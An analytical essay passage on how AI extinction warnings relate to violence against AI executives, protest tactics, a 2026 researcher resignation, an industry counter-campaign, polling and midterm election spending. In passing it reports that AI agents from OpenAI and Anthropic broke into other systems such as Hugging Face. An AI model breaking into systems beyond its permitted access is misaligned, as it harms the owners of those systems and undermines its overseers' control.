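Most of the other incidents have weaker links to extinction warnings, or no established link. The main exception came in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Callers had told police that one of Stop AI's original organisers had threatened to buy high-powered weapons and kill OpenAI employees, according to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026). Stop AI said it had found his home unlocked and empty and had alerted security at the major AI companies, but that it knew of no specific threat.

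A few days before the attack on Altman's property, someone fired into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a new data centre. He found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. The note suggests a local dispute, although the police had not shared a motive when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered the case.

Two days after the petrol bomb, police arrested two people over a possible shooting from a car near Altman's home, which many people assumed was a second attack on him. The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) reported that police gave no motive, and Gizchina reported that OpenAI said there was no indication that anyone had targeted the house.

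*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, and the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. That month a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children over a supposed theft. In September protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). In November a South Korean man told Anthropic's chatbot that he would blow up the company's headquarters, apparently as a joke after its answers frustrated him, and police raided his home (Digital Journal, 2026, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*).

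In April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported "no clear trend" of violence related to AI. By July, Ellis and colleagues described a surge of violent rhetoric and threats. But incidents targeting people who work in AI can have different causes, such as anger about data centres, a personal grievance or a bad joke, so the total number of incidents is a poor measure of the effect of extinction warnings.

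### Thirty-four messages

PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that Moreno-Gama had joined its public chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, roughly one every three weeks. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. According to The Decoder (2026), they banned him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages as part of the usual process but stopped on realising that investigators might need them. KRDO reported that he had also talked with the hosts of a podcast about AI about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

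PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI also argued that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because frightened people who have no legitimate outlet may act alone. This is plausible, and nobody can count the people PauseAI may have calmed down, but this case gives the argument little support. Moreno-Gama had access to a peaceful group for two years, and that evidently didn't prevent what he is accused of.

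### Who blamed the "doomers"

Several people used the attack against the wider movement. According to Political Bytes (2026), Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that condemning the violence was not enough and that "doomers" should look seriously at "what they have helped incite". He singled out the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. NonZero Newsletter quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, saying that the doomers' ideas "do have consequences". It also quotes the newsletter writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who attributed the attack to "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk. OpenAI would benefit if its critics lost credibility, though Lehane may also have been sincerely worried about his colleagues' safety.

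These accusations have a serious argument behind them. Tech Policy Press compares apocalyptic warnings about AI to the beliefs of violent movements such as the Islamic State, whose followers thought ordinary moral rules no longer applied as the end of the world approached. The Dossier argues more philosophically that if someone judges actions only by their consequences and thinks AI may kill everyone, there seems to be almost nothing they should refuse to do to stop it.

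The size of the danger from AI can't justify an action that doesn't reduce it. If someone killed an AI company's chief executive, the company would appoint another, its competitors would carry on, and politicians would probably be less willing to listen to anyone who shared the killer's views. But this argument depends on an estimate of the consequences, and a disturbed or desperate person may estimate them differently. A rule against violence is safer because it doesn't depend on each person's estimate.

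The industry has also used apocalyptic language. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after he and other chief executives spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. Altman was less hostile to his critics than Lehane was, and wrote that much of the criticism came from sincere concern and was "quite valid". Experts quoted by Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, blame talk of AI as inevitable, because it can make people desperate. This is compatible with blaming apocalyptic language, since a person who thinks AI is deadly may be more dangerous if they also think no lawful action can stop it.

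None of this shows how much any particular warning contributed. Millions of people have heard that AI could cause extinction and have not attacked anyone, so the message by itself very rarely leads to violence. But if it reaches enough people, it could still lead a few of them to violence. That gives campaigners a reason to say plainly that violence is wrong and that lawful action could work. It is a weaker reason to stop describing the danger, particularly if the danger is real.

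### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

Research on other movements gives some idea of how blockades affect a cause, though two of the main studies seem to disagree at first. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protest reduces support for a movement. In five of their six experiments, people's dislike of the tactics also reduced their support for the movement's central cause.

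*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in all, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement, whose tactics and aims varied. When the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

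Both findings can be true because the first study measured support for the movement that carried out the protest, while the second measured support for a more moderate group with the same cause. Suppose a blockade lowers support for the blockaders from 30% to 20% and raises support for a group that only marches from 40% to 43%. Whether the cause gains or loses would depend on which group politicians associate with it and on whether people also turn against its demands.

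Polling around climate protests shows a similar contrast. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. Studying a real protest is more realistic than running an online experiment, but the study had no comparison group that had missed the news, so the 2.6-point rise could partly reflect something else that happened that month.

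In a 2022 University of Pennsylvania survey of Americans, 46% said that disruptive, nonviolent climate protests decreased their support for efforts to address climate change, and 13% said that the protests increased it. These answers may overstate the backfire, because people annoyed by a protest may say it put them off the cause even if their views on the cause haven't changed. Asking the same people about climate policy before and after a protest avoids this problem.

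### Can the public tell PauseAI from Stop AI?

In the radical flank experiments, participants read descriptions that clearly distinguished the two groups. Friends of the Earth was already a familiar organisation, more than 50 years old, when Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway. PauseAI and Stop AI, by contrast, are new, have similar names and warn about the same danger. After the attack on Altman's home, Goldman (2026), *Pause AI and Stop AI*, profiled them together in Fortune as groups "facing questions". The July march used the name Stop the AI Race, which is easy to confuse with Stop AI. In November, people outside Anthropic's headquarters chanted "Stop AI!" as police took one of the blockaders away.

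On the same day, police arrested at least four people for blocking the Nasdaq building in New York. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, a different group was protesting there. That group, Stop Funding Billionaires, was worried mainly that ordinary workers' pensions would lose money on AI shares. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily think that one organisation had blocked doors in both cities.

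The effect of a Stop AI blockade on support for PauseAI could depend on how many people can tell the two groups apart. Suppose, hypothetically, that support for PauseAI rises by 3 percentage points among people who can, and falls by 8 points among people who can't, because they think PauseAI carried out the blockade. PauseAI then gains support overall only if more than 8 in 11 people, or about 73%, can tell the groups apart. The same protest could therefore help PauseAI in a well-informed city and hurt it in the rest of the country.

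The comparison is even less reassuring for the attack on Altman's home. Participants in the study by Simpson and colleagues could contrast a moderate group with a radical one, whereas Moreno-Gama apparently acted alone, and some commentators called him a "PauseAI activist". If the public believes he was one, the attack would count against the moderates instead of making them look reasonable. PauseAI's quick statement about his 34 messages was therefore useful even to people who already knew that the group opposed violence, because it gave journalists facts to distinguish him from the group.

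Companies' reactions may matter as well as the public's. Ellis and colleagues report that executives are reconsidering their personal security and how they talk about their products. Anthropic is developing a system to track anti-AI activism, according to *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). Companies have good reason to look for threats of violence, but peaceful campaigners may find it harder to get private meetings if security staff treat them as potential attackers.

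Nobody appears to have published a survey that measured support for AI safety groups or policies before and after an AI protest or attack. Fortune (2026) found people on Instagram and TikTok applauding the attack, with comments such as "Finally some good news on my feed", but people who comment on such posts don't represent the public. A polling firm could ask the same few thousand people about PauseAI, Stop AI and a specific safety law every month, so that it would have answers from before the next blockade. Researchers could also run the radical flank experiment with the real AI groups, telling only half the participants which group marches and which blocks doors.

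## The AI warnings of September 2026, the counter-campaign and the midterm elections

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old researcher, announced in a thread of seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. The thread drew far more attention to the risk of extinction from AI than any march or blockade had. Within a week, the heads of several leading AI companies had backed slower development, and President Trump had called the danger a hoax. Americans voted in the midterm elections eight weeks after the thread.

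### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. The thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Carl Sagan's article on nuclear winter appeared in a supplement with a circulation of about 30 million. Comparing the two figures overstates Coxon's reach, because one person can view a post many times.

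That night Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. His estimate made headlines, such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that he had also said the risk from current models was low. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. According to a Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, he thought Anthropic took extinction seriously but had not solved how to align a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to do so.

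Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On Saturday 12 September he published a 3,800-word essay (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, 2026). In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He did not propose a halt, and expected that progress would "still seem fast".

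His most concrete proposal was that the leading companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported pacing development. Other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

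In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar backed a bill, but politicians were already paying attention to AI before Coxon spoke out. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes members of both parties floating proposals because of the summer's cyber incidents.

President Trump responded on Truth Social on Monday 14 September. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and compared the fear of AI taking over to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. Around the same time, the White House shared a Pentagon post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Many of AI safety's donors and staff come from effective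 altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

### Why this resignation and not an earlier one

Researchers had resigned over safety before. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, his posts got roughly 6 million views, about one twenty-eighth as many as Coxon's. Seniority can't explain the difference, because Leike had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence and was much better known in the field than Coxon.

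Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who is sceptical of extinction warnings, argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that earlier warnings were like matches struck on damp ground, and that by September the ground had dried out. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had since disclosed break-ins by its own models. OpenAI had also produced a famous result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. People outside the industry had begun to suspect that they ought to care about AI.

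This fits the summer's focus groups, in which conservatives took the story of the Hugging Face break-in more seriously than warnings from famous people. Coxon cited the break-in as a warning that might help the companies coordinate.

Media coverage also helped the thread spread. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, appeared on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic coordination with the media rather than a mass political campaign, and thinks nobody involved knew how far the thread would travel. Coxon's colleagues then called the thread "broadly accurate", which made him hard to dismiss as a disgruntled employee.

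Luck probably explains some of the thread's reach. A few posts get most of the attention on social media because people share what others are already sharing. In another week, it might have reached 10 million views, and a campaigner who tries to copy it could easily fail. The attention was also brief. Twelve days after paddo's count, the total was 173 million, so about 98% of the views had come in the first five days.

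### What stood behind the 10%

Coxon and Hubinger were reporting what they believed after working inside the companies, not presenting new papers. The evidence that most alarmed people was the agents' behaviour in July.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a number from someone with Hubinger's title misleads the public and journalists, who take "10%" for an expert estimate even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, also agrees with the engineer Bryan Cantrill that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear.

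Gold is right that Hubinger's 10% isn't based on data the way an insurer's estimate is. But if he had said only that the risk was "serious", readers could have taken him to mean anything from one in a million to one in two. By giving a number and saying "personally", he made clear how likely he thought the risk was and that this was his own view. The real problem was that headlines repeated the 10% without the distinction between today's models and a future superintelligence. Readers who think he was describing the chatbot on their phone will find him ridiculous in a few years, even if he was right about superintelligence.

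Lambert disagrees with Hubinger about the substance. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and that nobody has shown that recursive self-improvement would cause it. He expects self-improvement to bring much smaller gains than people at the leading companies predict, because AI is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and people still have to build models and allocate computing power. But he takes seriously the risk of AI disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and thinks it would be harmful to dismiss the whole discussion because they haven't happened yet.

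### Ten thousand tweets and nine lines of attack

Criticism of the safety movement rose as quickly as interest in it. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) is the most detailed study of that criticism so far. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their promises, so he is not a neutral observer.

He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and plotted how often each appeared per day. The nine included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR (an independent group that tests AI models), and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All of these arguments were already circulating, but the frequency of each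 jumped immediately after Coxon resigned.

Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the White House. They included Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that helps pay for it. Johnston also found prolific critics with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who dismiss the risk of extinction as industry hype. He concludes that the critics are largely running the kind of paid influence campaign they accuse safety groups of running.

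Johnston makes a good case that people with a financial interest in avoiding regulation were very active, but his evidence for coordination is weaker. A thread with 170 million views would have caused a jump in criticism even if the critics had never spoken to each other, and posts in favour of AI safety must have jumped too. Shared drafts, payments, or identical wording posted within minutes would be better evidence. The accounts are also not a random sample, because Johnston looked for ones that were pushing the story.

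The industry's share of the backlash also depends on whether one counts accounts or posts. Suppose 1,000 accounts attacked the safety movement. Fifty had industry ties and posted 60 times each, while the other 950 posted three times each. The industry accounts would be 5% of the critics but would have written 51% of the posts.

### The critics' case about money

Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying hard to publicise their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, which has funded AI safety groups for years, has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Critics can also point to the $40 million Anthropic gave to Public First Action, a nonprofit that promotes AI regulation, because the resulting rules might burden Anthropic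 less than its smaller rivals.

One version of the criticism of METR is also reasonable, and would be even if all the critics worked for venture capital firms. If outside evaluators are going to have badges and laptops inside every major laboratory, the public should know who pays them, who used to employ them, and what happens when they object.

But some of the industry's money went to opposing regulation and some to supporting it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, while in July more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories endorsed slowing down. Knowing who paid for an argument is a reason to check it carefully, but it can't settle whether an AI system could escape human control.

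The counter-campaign may have helped to turn the White House against the warnings, though the administration had been dismissive since at least Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris in 2025. The president's hoax posts did not end official interest in the risk. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, had held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also told Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way of reporting incidents. Official interest therefore seems no weaker than it was in the summer.

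### Most people agree, but few vote on it

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% combined. In a Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The ten-point gap means little, because the questions differ and someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a danger they think is remote.

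In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A larger share, 86%, supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

These figures come from a single poll, so they can't show whether September's warnings changed opinion. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% said more harm, little different from March. Coxon's thread seems to have had little effect on that view, though people who already expected harm may have become more worried about extinction in particular.

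According to Johnston, the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's salience rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the center that organised the 2023 extinction statement, described the same surge and attributed part of it to the chief executives' calls for a slowdown.

In an NBC exit poll from the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share of any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exit poll let voters call several issues major, whereas Buchanan's figure appears to reflect a choice among them, so AI could matter to most voters while coming first for almost none. Even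 in the exit poll, more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*).

Neither figure is about extinction. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so its results don't separate voters worried about extinction from those worried about electricity bills.

### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

The clearest sign of polarisation comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

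| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

In 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be worried about AI, but by 2026 liberals were more likely to be worried, by 17 percentage points. If the two groups were the same size, the overall share worried would have risen from 43.5% to 52.5%, so the movement gained support overall while opinion began to divide by ideology.

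These figures cover only two dates, three years apart. The gap could have opened gradually, or mostly after Trump returned to office and his administration embraced the AI industry. It may have opened before Coxon's thread, so the figures can't show that September's warnings divided the country.

The figures also don't show that the warnings turned conservatives against the idea, since their level of concern hardly changed. But the warnings could still have backfired by preventing a rise in concern. AI became far more capable over those three years and broke into other people's computers. If conservative concern would otherwise have risen by, say, ten points, something held it down, perhaps the president's attitude or a dislike of the people giving the warnings. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

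Politicians were less divided than the poll suggests. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Republicans and Democrats had similar averages on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but differed on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Yet data centres were the issue that united voters. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Newsweek's webinar that there was little difference between the parties in places that voted to restrict them.

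### Adding up the election money

Both sides spent money through super PACs, American campaign funds that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Three networks did most of the AI-related spending.

- Leading the Future opposed strict regulation and wanted one federal law to override the states' laws. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing.
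- Public First, with Anthropic's money behind it, supported candidates from both parties who favoured binding safety rules.
- Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they linked to the AI industry. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, calls them AI populists, because they object mainly to who controls AI.

Published totals vary because they count different things.

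| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $27.9 million | Industry super PACs' independent spending on federal races, to 6 November (Gage) |
| $28.4 million | Leading the Future and its affiliates, to mid-October (Hashim and Irwin) |
| $44.4 million | Safety and populist super PACs' independent spending on federal races, to 6 November (Gage) |
| $48 million | Safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October (Curi) |
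| $63 million | Public First's own figure for itself |

The two figures from Gage, which total $72.3 million, come from the news site Transformer's tracker of Federal Election Commission reports. Public First's $63 million can't all be part of that total, because the tracker shows only $44.4 million for the entire safety side. The most likely explanation is that Public First's figure includes spending by its nonprofit arm, overheads and money it passed to other groups, such as the $3 million it gave in October to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a longtime supporter of AI safety laws in California. Adding the $63 million to the tracker's total would count some of the money twice.

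By any of these measures, the safety side outspent the industry, which few people expected in 2025. Leading the Future's campaign seems to have been part of the reason. Jacob Eliosoff, a New York fund manager, told Curi that he started giving because he didn't want a rich and ruthless group to frighten politicians into silence. Brockman withdrew a second $25 million donation after a revolt by OpenAI's staff, and another major donor reportedly regretted giving.

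The industry group's biggest known target was Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who supported AI safety laws. It spent $8.2 million against him in a congressional primary, more than a quarter of its total spending by October. Bores had been polling in single digits before the group got involved, and the attacks made him nationally famous, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had co-sponsored New York's AI safety bill and backed a moratorium on data centres. The spending may still have discouraged other politicians from proposing AI bills, but that effect is hard to measure.

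### A Democratic year

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans (Franzen 2026, *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*) and, by Gage's later count, more than 40 House seats. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it had picked. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

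The populist groups had an even better record, and Gage credits them with 11 defeats from 11 targets. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 defeats represent ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each of those nine had a 90% chance of losing anyway, there was a 39% chance that all nine would lose. The true chance was probably higher, because a national swing affects every race at once. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the effect of the swing.

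Public First's results come closer to a test, because it backed candidates from both parties. Gage names nine of its general-election candidates. All four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for eight of the nine, compared with five for predicting that every Public First candidate would win. In one Florida district, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

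*Newsweek* reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records as AI boosters. Judging whether those records hurt them requires a comparison with the Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, about 12 of the 15 losers would be expected to be boosters even if their records made no difference.

Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks that AI decided certain local races and ballot measures but did not generally decide how people voted. Hashim's view seems closer to the evidence, because a Democratic year with an unpopular president explains most of the results without AI.

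### What the advertisements were about

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, approving 27 that restricted or opposed them and rejecting 13 that would have helped developers. These votes are the best evidence that AI itself influenced voters, because the measures had no party labels on the ballot.

The November ballot measures on data centres are poor evidence that extinction warnings swayed voters. A Gallup survey in May, four months before Coxon resigned, found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Officials generally have to settle a November ballot weeks or months ahead, so most of the measures were probably under way by September. Voters complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

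Campaign advertising seems to have followed the same concerns. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis in Semafor quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The best-known advertisements called Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about promoting a data centre for the president than about voters' living costs. She lost, despite several million dollars of support from Leading the Future's network.

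Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of these advertisements mentioned extinction. It had ranked last in message tests before the election, so campaign consultants had a good reason to leave it out. At least one successful candidate did discuss the danger, though in his platform. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and proposed a ban on superintelligent AI and on recursive self-improvement. He then beat Mike Rogers, whom a pro-AI group had supported with about $1 million. His win shows that a candidate can take this position and win in a good year for his party, but not that the position gained him votes.

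The warnings could have helped indirectly. Persily thought that AI executives' public statements about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties about the technology. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, found that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any single thing AI had done. A resignation that led the news for days could add to that feeling, and a voter might express it by opposing a data centre. To test this, a pollster would have had to ask the same voters about extinction and data centres in August and again in October.

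CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters overall opposed local data centres. A safety group that assumes these voters support its own agenda may be disappointed, because moving a data centre to another state satisfies the neighbours without addressing superintelligence.

### Legislation after the election

By December the warnings had led to voluntary commitments and proposals, but not to a federal law limiting how fast companies develop AI. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that on 30 November Amodei disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic and called for legislation. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, so nobody should treat the danger as a matter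 of fixed odds.

Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The fourth principle, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, addresses the danger that Hubinger described in September. The fifth would pace the development of the most capable systems more generally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who also fears that AI could cause human extinction, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

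Hashim expected Congress to pass a strong law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. By his count the morning after the election, the Democrats would reach 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. He also thought the defeat might make Trump more willing to sign. This is an optimistic forecast from a journalist who favours regulation, but the election made such a law more likely, whether or not AI influenced how people voted.

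Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide despite its large majority, because many different kinds of Democrat won. They also think the new policies will have to affect people's daily lives in time for 2028. A child-safety law or a moratorium on data centres would do so more visibly than a limit on the pace of laboratory research, so extinction risk could become a lower priority even in a friendly Congress.

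### Stop, lead, or pick a party

The success of the warnings has sharpened two disagreements among advocates. One is about what to ask of the companies. Some advocates want to persuade every developer to stop making AI more capable, while others want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's response illustrate the two positions. Coxon and Amodei agreed about much of the danger, but Coxon left and Amodei published a plan to keep building, but more slowly.

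Supporters of staying in front argue that a careful company can't restrain its competitors if it falls behind, though OpenAI's founders used much the same argument. A law would reduce the disagreement, because a limit on every company wouldn't require any of them to fall behind. Until such a law exists, a donor who supports both camps is paying some people to recruit for the careful laboratories and others to discourage recruits from joining.

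The other disagreement is about political parties. Public First supported both Republicans and Democrats so that both parties would take up the issue, but most of the Republicans it supported lost. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, argues that the Republican leadership has put itself at odds with most Americans and that Democrats should say so boldly. Her group also opposed some Democrats, and Democratic critics said this could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate.

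Attacking Republicans was a good bet in 2026, but it could make a safety bill harder to pass in Congress. Even if all 56 Democratic senators support the bill, it needs four Republicans to pass the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which means 11 Republican senators and, on Hashim's highest estimate of 261 Democratic seats, 29 House Republicans.
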